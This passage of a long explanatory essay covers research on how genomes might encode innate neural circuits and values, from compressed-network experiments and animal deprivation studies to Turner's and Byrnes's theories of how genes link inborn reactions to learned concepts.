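| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

The researchers shuffled the generated weights in the digit network to check that the g-networks had captured more than the general spread of the weights. The digit network's innate performance fell to chance, so the arrangement of the weights mattered. The shuffled network still learned much faster than one with ordinary random weights, which suggests that the benefit for later learning came partly from weights of roughly the right sizes.

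The largest compression came from BeamRider, a video game in which the player shoots down enemy ships. The p-network had 3.3 million parameters, and its innate performance stayed close to the fully trained level up to about 3,500-fold compression, where the g-networks had fewer than a thousand parameters in total. But training only about doubles the score of a random network in this game, so the g-networks had less to encode than the size of the p-network suggests.

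The compression factor also depends on how oversized the original network was. Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023), in *Complex computation from developmental priors*, trained a digit reader with no middle layer and only 7,840 weights, and it scored 93 per cent. The g-networks that reached 94 per cent had 1,973 parameters. Compared with this smaller digit reader, the compression is about fourfold, not 322-fold. The g-networks are still smaller, but most of the 322-fold figure comes from starting with a network far larger than the task requires.

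This makes it hard to compare these factors with the human brain's mismatch of about 600,000. This mismatch is over a hundred times the BeamRider result, but the g-network method allows higher factors for larger networks. Nobody knows, either, how much of a brain's wiring is redundant in the way most of the digit network was.

Compression gave the photograph networks a head start but didn't make them learn faster. Shuvaev and colleagues took the learning curve of a compressed network and shifted it along the time axis, and it lay on top of the curve for a network that had started from random weights. The compressed network simply joined that curve partway up. They also put Zador's argument for the value of a head start into a small model. If c(t) is the share of decisions an animal gets right at time t, and α measures how dangerous mistakes are, its chance p(t) of still being alive changes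 as

$$p(t+1) = p(t)\,[1-\alpha(1-c(t))]$$

With α at 0.1, an animal that is right 94 per cent of the time has a 99.4 per cent chance of surviving the next step, compared with 91 per cent for one that guesses among ten options. If neither learns, their chances of surviving ten steps are 94 and 39 per cent. Within several dozen generations of the researchers' simulation, animals with high innate performance had replaced those that had to learn everything.

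### What the algorithm leaves out

Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that evolution can't use gradient descent. They also describe the feedback from trained weights to the genome as a form of Lamarckian evolution, in which offspring inherit what their parents acquired during life. In the model, whatever the p-network learns in one cycle goes straight into the g-networks that generate the p-network for the next cycle.

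The paper argues that the net effect is nevertheless similar to that of Darwinian evolution, and cites the Baldwin effect. If animals benefit from learning a behaviour quickly, selection favours genomes that give them a better start, until the behaviour is largely inborn. Selection could therefore move a species in the same direction as the algorithm, but it has far less information to work with. In each cycle, the g-network for the first layer of the digit reader receives target values for about 100,000 weights. Even under the generous limit of Hledík and colleagues, natural selection could gain only a few hundred bits per generation. So the experiments show that small genomes for these circuits exist, but not that natural selection could find them.

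There is some evidence that gradient-free search can work on short encodings. In *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation based on canonical cell type connectivity*, Granier, Wilmes and colleagues (2026) propose that a few blueprints of connections between cell types describe most of the wiring of the cortex. They report that this compressed description is particularly suitable for gradient-free search, and call the result a first step towards modelling how functional circuits evolve.

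The researchers also built a strong assumption about images into the photograph network, so the g-networks didn't have to encode it. Each neuron receives input from a small patch of the image, and neurons covering different patches share the same weights. Early on, untrained g-networks produced such poor weights for the network's nine layers that its output was zero, and gradient descent could not improve them. The researchers therefore blended the generated weights with the trained ones and phased the trained ones out. The trained weights still counted for 37 per cent of the blend after 20 cycles, and for less than 1 per cent after 100. An evolving species has no comparable period in which a bad genome does no harm.

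### Wiring by genes

The model of Barabási and colleagues stays closer to the biology of surface molecules, and it avoids the Lamarckian step. It generates all the weights from two tables:

$$W = X\,O\,X^{T}$$

X records how active each gene is in each neuron, with a row for each neuron and a column for each gene. O records how strongly the products of any two genes promote or discourage a connection. Suppose one neuron has gene 1 active at level 2, another has gene 3 active at level 1, and O gives 0.5 for that pair of genes. The connection then has a weight of 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1. An earlier version of the model predicted wiring rules for the electrical junctions between neurons in *C. elegans*.

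Gradient descent adjusts X and O directly to reduce the error on the task. After each batch of images, the program discards the weights and builds new ones from the revised tables, so the genome never has to copy trained weights. On the small digit reader, one gene gave nearly 25 per cent accuracy at birth, five genes gave more than 80 per cent, and nine matched the trained network's 93 per cent. But this hardly compresses the network, because the model has to store the activity of every gene in every neuron. With nine genes, that takes about 90 per cent as many parameters as the original weights.

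The spatial version of the model needs far fewer parameters and also explains where a neuron's label could come from. Neurons sit on a grid, and each gene is most active at one point and fades with distance from it. Each gene's pattern takes three numbers, two for the position of its centre and one for its spread, so the total no longer depends on the number of neurons. For a network with a middle layer, this version scored above 80 per cent with roughly 150 parameters, a compression of about 4,000-fold. The g-network scored 79 per cent at 1,038-fold compression.

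Much of the compression seems to reflect how few learned parameters the digit task requires, whatever they encode. Barabási and colleagues also generated weights by multiplying a fixed table of random numbers by a small table of learned ones. On the network with a middle layer, this method did about as well as the spatial genes for the same number of learned parameters. On CIFAR-10, the spatial version reached only 52.5 per cent accuracy, although a conventional version of the same network with the same number of parameters reached 50.6 per cent. The conventional version shared weights across the image, while the spatial one had to build each neuron's connections separately.

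### Wiring by cell type and chance

Genes could also specify only how likely two types of neuron are to connect, and leave the choice of individual cells to chance. In *Structure induces computational function in networks with diverse types of spiking neurons*, Stöckl, Lang and Maass (2021) built networks of neurons that communicate in brief pulses, as most real ones do. The probability of a connection between two neurons depended on their types and the distance between them. Setting these probabilities was enough to give the networks basic computing abilities without any learning, but only if there were a substantial number of neuron types. One would expect this, because the rules can't distinguish between two neurons of the same type in the same place. Estimates put the number of types in a single area of the cortex at well over a hundred.

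*Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (Lachi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), from Zador's group and collaborators, adapted this idea to networks that gradient descent can train. For each pair of cell types, the genome stores the mean and spread of a bell curve, and development draws every weight for that pair from the curve. A layer with 128 neurons on each side has 16,384 connections, but with 16 types on each side the genome stores only 512 numbers, two for each of the 256 pairs. The number of types can range from one, which gives an ordinary random network, to one per neuron, which gives no compression.

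On digits and photographs, this stochastic model had better innate performance than the g-network model at high compression, and worse at low compression. Lachi and colleagues attribute the loss at low compression to a penalty in the training objective that keeps the spreads above zero, so some noise always remains. They conclude from the gain at high compression that randomness may be especially useful to animals with large brains. However, the new model both adds randomness and replaces the g-network with a table of cell types, and the table could be responsible for some of the difference.

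They also trained the model to make simulated bodies move forward. With 128 types and no compression, it reached about 75 per cent of an ordinary trained network's reward on a four-legged "ant" and about 45 per cent on a two-legged "half-cheetah". The genome had room for every connection, so these losses must come from the random wiring or the training method it required. Performance declined gradually as the number of types fell, then dropped sharply at around 16, which fits Stöckl and colleagues' finding that a code based on types needs many of them.

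In the ant task with 64 types, networks with randomly drawn weights did better on average than a network with every weight set to its mean. Lachi and colleagues take this as evidence that noise in development can be an advantage, and give a mathematical argument for how training produces the effect. However, training had rewarded only networks with randomly drawn weights, so the genome had adapted to noise. An animal whose ancestors had developed without noise might have evolved better mean weights.

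Random wiring can be good enough in a real nervous system. *Structural and functional properties of a probabilistic model of neuronal connectivity* describes a model of the swimming circuit of a newly hatched tadpole. The model can generate many different wiring diagrams, which vary about as much as measurements from different animals, and the resulting circuits reliably produce activity like that of real swimming. A second version of the model lists a connection probability for every pair of neurons, and this list is no shorter than a wiring diagram. This version therefore doesn't show how a genome could compress the probabilities, though it does show that the exact connections don't matter.

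### Inheriting a scaffold

A genome could also supply part of a circuit and leave the rest to learning. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes a network made of a chain of identical modules, each with 20 to 80 neurons connected in loops. The network reads a stream of 0s and 1s and has to report, for example, whether the number of 1s among the last N digits is odd or even. The first module handles N = 2. Once its accuracy passes 98 per cent, the program adds a copy of the module for N = 3, and so on. The copies keep the original's internal wiring, and a g-network generates only the connections from each module to the next.

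Such a chain has 38 links between modules when N = 40. With 80 neurons per module, direct training has to set 6,400 weights for each link, or about 243,000 in all. The g-network's size hardly changes as the chain grows, because it reuses much the same wiring at every link. In the generated networks, the connections between one pair of modules had a correlation of 0.67 to 0.90 with those between another, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 under direct training. For modules with fewer than 60 neurons, the generated connections also withstood random disturbance better. However, the method was more sensitive to its starting point, and some g-networks took a while to begin learning.

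These networks have no innate performance comparable to the scores for digits or BeamRider, because every module also has output connections that are learned during training. Hamidi and colleagues present the design as a model of an animal that is born with useful modules and must learn from experience how to connect them to a task. A genome can be even shorter if the animal learns the last layer of wiring during its lifetime.

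## How much behaviour and preference is really inborn?

A computer model can show that a small genome is able to encode a working circuit, but finding out which abilities real animals inherit takes experiments on animals. Researchers remove some experience from an animal's early life, for example by hatching chicks in the dark or giving newborn mice to foster parents of another species, and see what the animal can still do. If a behaviour appears anyway, it didn't depend on that experience.

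### Burrows dug without a teacher

Two closely related North American mice dig different burrows. The oldfield mouse (*Peromyscus polionotus*) digs a long entrance tunnel to a nest chamber, then a second tunnel that climbs from the nest and stops just below the surface. If a snake enters, the mouse can break out through the second tunnel. The deer mouse (*Peromyscus maniculatus*) digs one short tunnel with a nest at the end. Weber, Peterson and Hoekstra (2013), in *Discrete genetic modules are responsible for complex burrow evolution in Peromyscus mice*, measured wild oldfield burrows at eight sites and found an average total length of 181 centimetres. Burrows in compact, silty soil were shallower but no shorter.

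The researchers then tested captive-bred mice that had never touched sand. Each mouse spent two nights in an enclosure with 700 kilograms of sand, and the researchers made a cast of any burrow it dug. Both species dug their usual kind of burrow, and only the oldfield mice added escape tunnels.

These mice might still have learned something from their parents, so Metz, Bedford and colleagues (2017) swapped pups between the two species in *Evolution and Genetics of Precocious Burrowing Behavior in Peromyscus Mice*. Deer mice raised by oldfield mice dug no complete burrows before 27 days of age, just like other deer mice. After that, they dug them about as often as deer mice raised by their own parents (4 of 14 mice, against 5 of 20), and never with an escape tunnel. Oldfield mice raised by deer mice were already digging burrows at 19 days, and half of them (8 of 16) dug escape tunnels, compared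 with 22 of 53 raised by their own parents. The groups are too small to rule out a modest effect of upbringing, but the species of the foster parents clearly doesn't determine the type of burrow.

Swapping pups after birth can't rule out an influence from the womb, but hybrids help with this. Weber and colleagues mated a female deer mouse with a male oldfield mouse, so the 13 offspring developed inside a deer mouse. All 13 dug escape tunnels, and their entrance tunnels were about as long as their father's.

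The researchers then mated the hybrids with deer mice. Each of the 272 mice in the next generation had a one-in-two chance of inheriting the oldfield version of any given piece of DNA. Three regions of the genome affected the length of the entrance tunnel, adding about 3 centimetres each, and a fourth affected whether the mouse dug an escape tunnel. If a tunnel of full oldfield length requires the oldfield version of all three length regions, the expected number of mice that dig one is

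$$272 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = 34$$

and 36 of them did. The match is suggestive, but the three regions together explain only about 15 per cent of the variation in tunnel length. Weber and colleagues estimate that genes account for about 24 per cent, and the rest presumably reflects circumstances and chance.

Harringmeyer, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *A single genetic locus lengthens deer mouse burrows via motor pattern evolution*, bred one region, less than half a per cent of the oldfield mouse genome, into otherwise ordinary deer mice. Their burrows lengthened from 11.0 to 13.6 centimetres. The researchers also filmed mice digging in a transparent tube. Oldfield mice start sooner than deer mice and spend more of their time digging. About 30 per cent of their digging movements are kicks with both hind legs, which throw loose sand out of the tunnel, compared with under 3 per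 cent in deer mice. The transferred region raised the share of kicks from about 4 to about 8 per cent but had no detectable effect on how soon the mice started or how long they dug.

Metz and colleagues had suggested that genes for long burrows might strengthen the drive to dig, which would make them part of the value prior. The region that Harringmeyer and colleagues isolated seems to change digging technique instead. An animal can therefore inherit the inclination to do something and the way it does it through separate genes.

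The four regions describe only the difference between two species, so they don't show how much DNA it takes to specify a burrow. Both species use the same six digging movements, and a cross can't identify the DNA behind these because the parents share it. Similarly, changing one line of a program can transform its output, but the program's length can't be inferred from that line. Hu, York and colleagues (2022), in *cis-Regulatory changes in locomotor genes*, found that the burrowing differences are associated with changes in the regulation of genes that affect coordination in laboratory mice, so evolution seems to have adjusted machinery that already existed.

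### Circuits that work before use

A six-day-old zebrafish larva turns and swims along with a scene that drifts past it, which keeps it in place in a flowing stream. In *Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity*, Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert (2024) raised larvae in total darkness and then showed them moving stripes. These larvae turned the right way 94.9 per cent of the time, compared with 96.7 per cent for larvae raised with light.

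Neurons fire spontaneously during development, even in the dark, and many neuroscientists think this activity tunes the circuits, much as it did in von der Malsburg's simulated cortex. To block this activity, the researchers kept other larvae in tricaine, an anaesthetic that stops the electrical spikes neurons use to signal, from 36 hours after fertilisation until the sixth day. These fish could swim as soon as they came out of the drug. They turned the right way 55 per cent of the time in the first hour (guessing would give 50), 75 per cent after two hours, 89 per cent after six and 93 per cent after a day.

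The fish might have improved because the drug was wearing off or because they were learning fast. To find out which, the researchers recorded activity across the brains of three larvae as they recovered from the drug for the first time. If the larvae were learning, their neurons should have responded at first to motion in general and only later come to prefer leftward or rightward motion. But the neurons preferred one direction from their first responses, as they did in normal fish that had spent only an hour under the drug.

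This is strong evidence that the circuit for detecting direction forms without practice. The evidence for swimming is weaker, because the treated fish always swam less than half as often as normal ones. Many had hunched backs and uninflated swim bladders, which could explain the difference, but the circuits that set the swimming rhythm may also need activity to mature. Tricaine also leaves some chemical signalling between neurons intact, so the neurons could still exchange information as they connected.

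Older experiments on mammals seemed to show that vision depends heavily on early experience. If one eye of a kitten stays shut, the visual cortex develops abnormally. The zebrafish paper points out that the cortex is much closer to normal if both eyes stay shut. When only one eye is shut, the open eye's connections can take over cortex that the shut eye would have used. Removing part of an animal's normal input can therefore do more damage than removing all of it, so the one-eye experiments make experience look more necessary than it is.

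The larva's response to stripes only steers its movement. A mouse's reaction to a looming shadow is closer to a value, since the mouse treats the shadow as something to avoid. Yilmaz and Meister (2013), in *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli*, described the reaction in laboratory mice, which had no experience of hawks. In *Visual spatial location influences selection of instinctive behaviours in mouse*, a dark disc expanding overhead sent mice running to a shelter in 42 of 56 trials. The same disc at the side did so in 36 of 68, and the mice typically took over a second longer to run. The reaction to an overhead disc can begin within a quarter of a second. *The neural circuits of innate fear* cites this speed as a sign that little processing is involved and that the eye may have a direct route to defence systems in the brainstem.

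Experience still affects how mice respond to the threat. Narushima, Agetsuma and Nabekura (2022), in *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice*, kept mice in the dark from 21 to 28 days of age and then showed them a looming disc for the first time. These mice ran for shelter in 22 per cent of trials and froze in 30 per cent, compared with 54 per cent and 7.5 per cent for mice from a lit box. The dark-reared mice could run just as fast and visited the shelter as often between trials. They evidently recognised the danger, but a week without light had changed how they responded.

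### What newly hatched chicks prefer

Chicks can walk and see within hours of hatching, so researchers can test their preferences before they have seen anything. Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005), in *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, tested 765 chicks that had hatched in total darkness. Each chick spent six minutes on a short runway with a screen at either end, and each screen showed 13 moving dots. In one film the dots marked the joints of a walking hen. Chicks spent more time near this film than near one where the dots turned together like a solid object, or one where the dots moved at random.

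The preference was quite unspecific. In another film, every dot moved exactly as it did in the walking hen but from a different starting position, so the dots no longer formed a hen or any other known animal. Chicks liked this film just as much. They also liked a walking cat, a predator, as much as a walking hen. Vallortigara and colleagues concluded that chicks favour semi-rigid motion, in which some points keep a fixed distance from each other (two points on the same shin, say) while others don't. Vertebrates move this way, unlike most other things. In a farmyard, the nearest thing that does is usually the mother, and imprinting, a rapid form of early learning, then teaches the chick to recognise her.

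Chicks' preference for faces is similarly broad. Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues (2011), in *The Evolution of Social Orienting*, found that chicks that had never seen a face preferred a picture of a human face to visual noise with the same colours and mix of coarse and fine detail. Human newborns also looked longer at the face. In earlier experiments with stuffed animals, chicks found a duck or a polecat as attractive as a hen. One leading theory is that chicks and babies share an inborn template of little more than three dark blobs in a triangle on an oval.

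Some of the chicks' preferences are more complex. In *Innate sensitivity to face-to-face biological motion*, Zanon, Lemaire and colleagues (2024) showed inexperienced chicks pairs of hens made of moving dots. Female chicks preferred pairs that faced each other to pairs that stood back to back, while males had no preference. So at least some chicks are born with a preference that depends on how two animals stand in relation to each other.

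### Lehrman's objection

Before their test, the chicks in Vallortigara's experiment spent half an hour on a slow treadmill in the dark, because earlier work had shown that such activity is crucial for these preferences to develop. This fits an argument the psychologist Daniel Lehrman made in his 1953 critique of Konrad Lorenz's theory of instinct. Lehrman argued that nobody can isolate an animal from everything, so experimenters should ask exactly what the animal has been missing. He objected to the word "innate" because people use it to label whatever the experiment left unexplained, and then stop looking for an explanation.

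Mallard ducklings prefer a mallard mother's call to a chicken's, even if they hatch alone in an incubator. But Gilbert Gottlieb found that they don't reliably show this preference if they hear neither their own voices nor their siblings' before hatching. An experiment that isolated ducklings only after they hatched would miss this effect, and the preference would seem to come from genes alone.

Lehrman's point limits what the burrowing experiments can show. Fostering and crossing show that genes cause the difference between the two species, but not that either species could develop its burrowing without experience. A young mouse may well learn from the sand as it digs. His objection matters less for the chick experiments. The chicks may need half an hour of walking for the preference to appear, but walking in the dark gives them no information about how a hen moves. That information must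 have come from somewhere else, most likely the genome.

### Monkeys without faces and networks without instincts

Two experiments on monkeys that grew up without seeing faces seem to contradict each other. In 2008 Yoichi Sugita reported on infant Japanese macaques whose human carers wore masks for 6 to 24 months. When the monkeys first saw photographs of faces, they looked at them more than at objects, and they could tell individual faces of both humans and monkeys apart. After a month of seeing faces of only one species, they could easily tell apart only faces of that species. In 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues described three macaques raised without seeing faces. These monkeys didn't look preferentially at faces and spent more time looking at hands. They also lacked the patches of visual cortex that respond mainly to faces in other macaques, although their patches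 for other categories had developed.

Differences between the tests may account for some of the disagreement. Sugita's monkeys chose between a face and an object, while those in the later study could look wherever they liked in pictures that often included hands, which had fed them all their lives. Their interest in hands could easily outweigh a weak inborn attraction to faces. That attraction might also fade if it goes unused, since human newborns' tendency to track simple face patterns declines after the first month or so. On this reading, a monkey inherits a slight attraction to faces and needs to see them to develop (or at least keep) the cortex that specialises in them. Arcaro and colleagues go further and argue that looking at faces isn't innate at all, but three animals are too few to settle that.

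Justin Wood's laboratory has used artificial networks to question whether another ability is inborn. Wood raised chicks in chambers where the only object they saw was a virtual one on a screen, and they learned to recognise it from new angles. In 2021 Wood and two colleagues simulated the view of an animal moving around such a chamber and trained general-purpose image networks on the simulated images. The networks also learned to recognise the object from new angles, which suggests that chicks may not need to inherit knowledge of how objects look as they turn. In 2023 the laboratory got similar results with transformers, which have fewer built-in assumptions about images.

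A brain that starts with very little could therefore learn a lot from one object. But the comparison only covers abilities that develop after visual input begins. It can't explain why a chick with no visual experience walks towards dots that move like an animal. It also can't explain why a chick treats the object as a parent, since training a network to recognise an object doesn't give it a tendency to approach that object.

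### Fear of snakes and spiders

Most of the evidence suggests that fear of snakes is learned, but that the readiness to learn it is inborn. Rhesus monkeys raised in laboratories generally show little fear of snakes. In the 1980s Susan Mineka and Michael Cook found that such monkeys soon became afraid after watching a wild-born monkey panic at one. They then edited videotapes to make the same panic look like a reaction to either a toy snake or artificial flowers. Monkeys that watched the snake version came to fear snakes, but those that watched the flower version didn't come to fear flowers. Monkeys also learned to fear a toy crocodile this way, but not a toy rabbit.

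Human infants show a similar bias. Judy DeLoache and Vanessa LoBue reported in 2009 that babies between 7 and 18 months old looked longer at films of snakes when they heard a frightened voice than a happy one. The voice made no such difference with films of other animals. The babies didn't appear to be afraid of the snakes. In a 2017 study by Stefanie Hoehl and colleagues, six-month-olds' pupils widened more at pictures of spiders and snakes than at pictures of flowers and fish. Wider pupils are a sign of arousal, which could equally be interest or fear.

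A readiness to learn still requires some inborn information about snakes, or the monkeys would have learned to fear flowers just as easily. That information may be crude, perhaps a detector for long, curving shapes. The genome doesn't have to store the fear itself, since a young monkey can learn it from older ones that have reason to be afraid. One advantage is that a troop living where there are no dangerous snakes doesn't waste time avoiding them.

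### Do babies prefer those who help?

The best-known evidence for inborn moral values in humans comes from a 2007 study by Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom. They showed infants a puppet show in which a wooden shape with eyes tried and failed to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the infants could reach for one of the two, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the helper.

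Critics soon suggested a simpler explanation. The climber bounced after reaching the top, and the infants might just have liked the character that appeared with the bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, tested the two explanations against each other and found that the infants' choices depended on whether the climber had looked towards its goal. But other laboratories had trouble reproducing the basic result. In a related show, in which a puppet struggles to open a box, 75 per cent of nine-month-olds had originally chosen the helper. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, tried twice to replicate this and failed. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, used animated versions of the hill show, with detailed advice from Hamlin,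 and 16 of 32 infants chose the helper.

The largest test came from ManyBabies, a consortium that repeats infant studies across many laboratories. For its fourth project, Kelsey Lucca and colleagues tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories. The 567 who met the inclusion criteria were between five and a half and ten and a half months old. In the hill show, 49.3 per cent chose the helper. In a version where the characters pushed an object with no eyes or goals, 55.9 per cent chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differs reliably from chance. With nearly 300 infants in each version, random variation would rarely move a result by more than about six percentage points, so these results rule out a preference near the original 26 out of 28 for this procedure.

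Other procedures might still detect a preference for helpers. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports a successful replication that used a show about a ball and measured where infants looked instead of what they reached for. The paper suggests that the ball show may produce a larger effect and that looking may be a more sensitive measure. The preference may also develop later than Hamlin and colleagues thought.

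Even a reliable preference at six months would be weak evidence that the value is inborn, because by then a baby has spent half a year with people who help it. *When shapes are more than shapes* notes that researchers can't deprive human babies of early learning as they can chicks. So there is no equivalent of the burrowing experiments for human values. The largest study of the best-known substitute, which tests whether babies prefer helpers, did not find that preference.

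### Which details are inborn?

A mouse can inherit the layout of a burrow, and a zebrafish can inherit neurons tuned to the direction of motion. Genes can therefore specify detail, so if innate values are compact, there must be another reason. The address problem that Turner raised may explain why only some details are heritable. An expanding shadow overhead always reaches the same part of the eye, and digging uses muscles that the genome helps to build. But genes cannot specify in advance what a particular mother hen will look like, and chicks inherit only a rough description of an animal.

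Mate choice in two other *Peromyscus* species, however, can depend on which species raised the animal. Harvard Magazine's *Sexual imprinting and speciation in deer mice* describes an experiment in which Delaney and Hoekstra swapped pups between cotton mice and white-footed mice. As adults, the cotton mice were willing to mate with the species that had raised them. Fostering also changed the preferences of male white-footed mice, but females still preferred their own species.

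A preference for one's own species over a closely related one is a very specific value, and female white-footed mice seem to develop it without learning it from their parents. They may rely on a smell, which could reach the brain by a fixed route much as the shadow does. If so, cotton mice could probably have inherited a similar preference, but they learn it from their parents instead. A pup in the wild almost always grows up with parents of its own species, so learning the preference works nearly as well as inheriting it, and it needs less information in the genome.

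## How can genes make an animal care about things its ancestors never met?

People care about many things that didn't exist when most human genes evolved, such as debt, exam grades and internet forums. Death and family are much older, but each person still has to learn the concepts. Genes can produce a mouse's reaction to a looming shadow with little more than a connection from the eye to the brainstem. In 2022 Alex Turner argued that genes can't connect a learned concept to fear or pleasure in this way, because the neurons that represent the concept probably differ from person to person. Other researchers have suggested how genes could make the connection indirectly.

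### The address problem

Turner started from artificial neural networks. Suppose engineers want an AI that values trees. During training, the network will probably develop some internal representation of trees, but nobody can say in advance which neurons will represent them or how. So before training, the engineers can't write a program that will later read off how many trees the AI believes there are. The same difficulty applies to genes, which have to lay down any hardwired circuit before the brain has learned its concepts. A small child, for example, may not have a concept of death.

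Turner doesn't object to the idea that genes build a detector for cute faces from the output of the retina, which arrives at a predictable place in the brain, and connect it to a reward. But he infers that they can't build a detector for thoughts about family, cheating on a partner, gaining power or another person's higher status. He thinks genes influence such thoughts only indirectly, through their effects on the whole brain.

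No single list of the neurons that represent death is right for everyone, and even a genome a million times larger wouldn't show which list fits a particular brain. The argument therefore doesn't depend on how much a genome can hold. At 37 bits per address, a list of a thousand neurons would take less than 5 kilobytes, and human DNA has room for about 160,000 lists of that size.

A genome large enough to specify every connection in the cortex could build in a concept of death at birth, in a known place. The human genome is too small for this, which helps explain why people have to learn the concept. But selection can only install concepts that mattered to earlier generations. Even with unlimited space in the genome, people would have to learn about debt, and the concept would form in a place in the brain that no gene specifies.

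Learning might put the same concept in roughly the same place in every brain, so that genes could build a circuit connecting to that place. Turner argues that such a circuit, if it exists, can't be an important reason why people care about each other. People blind from birth use the visual cortex for other tasks, so their concept of a person probably forms somewhere quite different, and the circuit would miss it. Yet they care about others just as sighted people do.

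One commenter suggested that genes could locate a concept in the brain by what its neurons respond to. The genome might store a few compressed images of trees, for example, and the brain could connect a reward to whichever neurons respond to them most strongly. The genome could similarly describe death as something that follows grave illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves other animals powerless. The description could be rough as long as it picked out the right neurons. Turner objected that many of the concepts in this description have no fixed location in the brain either. Quintin Pope, who worked with him on these ideas, added that children often have to hear from adults that death is bad. If genes had prepared an aversion to death, one would expect it to appear as soon as a child understood the concept. Pope thinks people can work out that death is bad from the other things they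 value.

Turner also estimated how likely he was to be wrong. At first he thought there was less than a 4 per cent chance that evolution had found a way to detect thoughts about other people. After talking to Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, he put the chance that genes have access to several interesting mental events at about 8 per cent. In August 2022 he lowered it to 3 per cent, partly because of Daniel Lehrman's critique of instinct. That seems a weak reason, since Lehrman's doubts about experiments on instinct don't show that genes can't access a concept.

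### Learned predictors of inborn reactions

Steven Byrnes agrees that genes can't specify where in the brain a learned concept will be. He proposes that the brain finds these concepts by learning to predict its own inborn reactions. In his model, the hardwired steering subsystem has its own sensory processing. For vision it uses the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that detects simple patterns of shape and motion. Byrnes thinks the brain needs both this structure and the visual cortex, though some authors regard the duplication as clumsy. Genes can connect a reaction to the largely innate circuits of the superior colliculus, but not to a pattern that the visual cortex may or may not learn.

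The learning subsystem then contains perhaps hundreds or thousands of circuits that Byrnes calls Thought Assessors. Each learns to predict one signal from the steering subsystem, such as the signal for a flinch, goosebumps or tears. Genes determine which signal an assessor predicts, and experience determines which neurons in the cortex it uses to do so. A simple version of such a predictor is

$$y=\sum_i w_i x_i,\qquad \Delta w_i=\eta\,(s-y)\,x_i$$

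Here xᵢ is the activity of neuron i in the cortex, wᵢ is the assessor's weight for that neuron, and y is the prediction. The signal s is 1 if the reaction occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and η is the learning rate.

Suppose η is 0.5 and a child flinches at a spider in the kitchen. One active neuron represents spiders and another represents the kitchen, so both weights rise from 0 to 0.5. The child then visits the kitchen twice without seeing a spider or flinching, and the kitchen neuron's weight falls to 0.25 and then 0.125. The spider neuron is inactive on those visits, so its weight stays at 0.5. The assessor now gives the spider neuron more weight than the kitchen neuron, although no gene specifies where the spider neuron is.

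Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who wrote about Byrnes's theory for Asterisk, used the same animal when he explained it to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. His example has five steps:

1. Something small and dark moves quickly towards a person's body. Hardwired circuits detect it, and the person flinches.
2. A group of neurons, perhaps in the hypothalamus, signals the flinch. The brain also treats the event as a penalty.
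3. An assessor, perhaps in the amygdala, learns which activity in the cortex came just before the flinch.
4. The cortex has a concept of a spider, built from many experiences, and this turns out to be a good predictor.
5. Later, someone says "there's a spider on your back". The words activate the concept, the assessor predicts a flinch, and the prediction sets off the inborn reaction.

The word "spider" can frighten a person even if it has never frightened them before, because the cortex uses much the same concept for a spider in view, a spider in a book and a spider someone mentions. The inborn detector supplies a few crude examples, and the learned concept extends them to situations the detector can't recognise.

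### Why the prediction has to produce a reward

An animal without an assessor could still learn to avoid spiders because seeing them is unpleasant, but Byrnes explains in the November 2025 post *Social drives 1* why this wouldn't be enough. Suppose a person sees a large spider and then closes their eyes. If only the sight of the spider produces a penalty, the penalty stops. The person might stay cautious for a while because a hidden spider resembles a visible one, but repeated experience would teach them that hidden spiders do no harm. An assessor prevents this by producing a real penalty when the person merely thinks a spider is near.

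Thoughts of hidden spiders usually pass without any skittering shape appearing. Byrnes suggests that the assessor still keeps the association because the steering subsystem often uses the assessor's prediction as its own signal. When it does, s equals y in the formula, so the error is zero and the weights don't change. The steering subsystem can instead override the prediction when its own senses or the state of the body provide better information.

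Attention helps attach the reaction to the right thought. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes imagines someone daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears. If the assessor learned from whatever was in mind then, the person would learn to fear Taylor Swift. Byrnes proposes that the brainstem first forces attention onto the spider, and that this assessor learns only while the person is attending to what they see.

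A simulation supports the general argument that learned behaviour needs a continuing source of reward. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) modelled learners that get social rewards from a caregiver. The caregiver's feedback trained an internal model, which supplied rewards after the caregiver left. This model kept the learners from losing the behaviour they had acquired and helped them apply it in new situations. The feedback came from another individual, though, so the simulation doesn't test whether inborn reactions can also train such a model.

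Assessors also have to keep learning as the cortex changes. A commenter on Byrnes's work pointed out that a parent's concept of their child changes as the child grows, and that the neurons that represent it may change too. An assessor trained only once, in infancy, would slowly lose accuracy.

### From spiders to shame

Social values are harder to explain, because no simple shape or sound reliably indicates "someone I respect thinks less of me". Marblestone told Patel that he would feel ashamed if he imagined the AI scientist Yann LeCun listening to him describe LeCun's theory badly. The thought would trigger shame even though that reaction evolved long before LeCun or podcasts existed.

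Byrnes's explanation begins with inborn detectors for human faces, voices and ways of moving. These switch on a signal in the steering subsystem, and assessors allow the thought of an absent person to switch it on too. The signal reduces attention to one's own bodily feelings for a fraction of a second. The cortex's model of these feelings normally has to match one's own body, but during that moment it can fit the other person instead. If a colleague looks stressed, the model represents stress.

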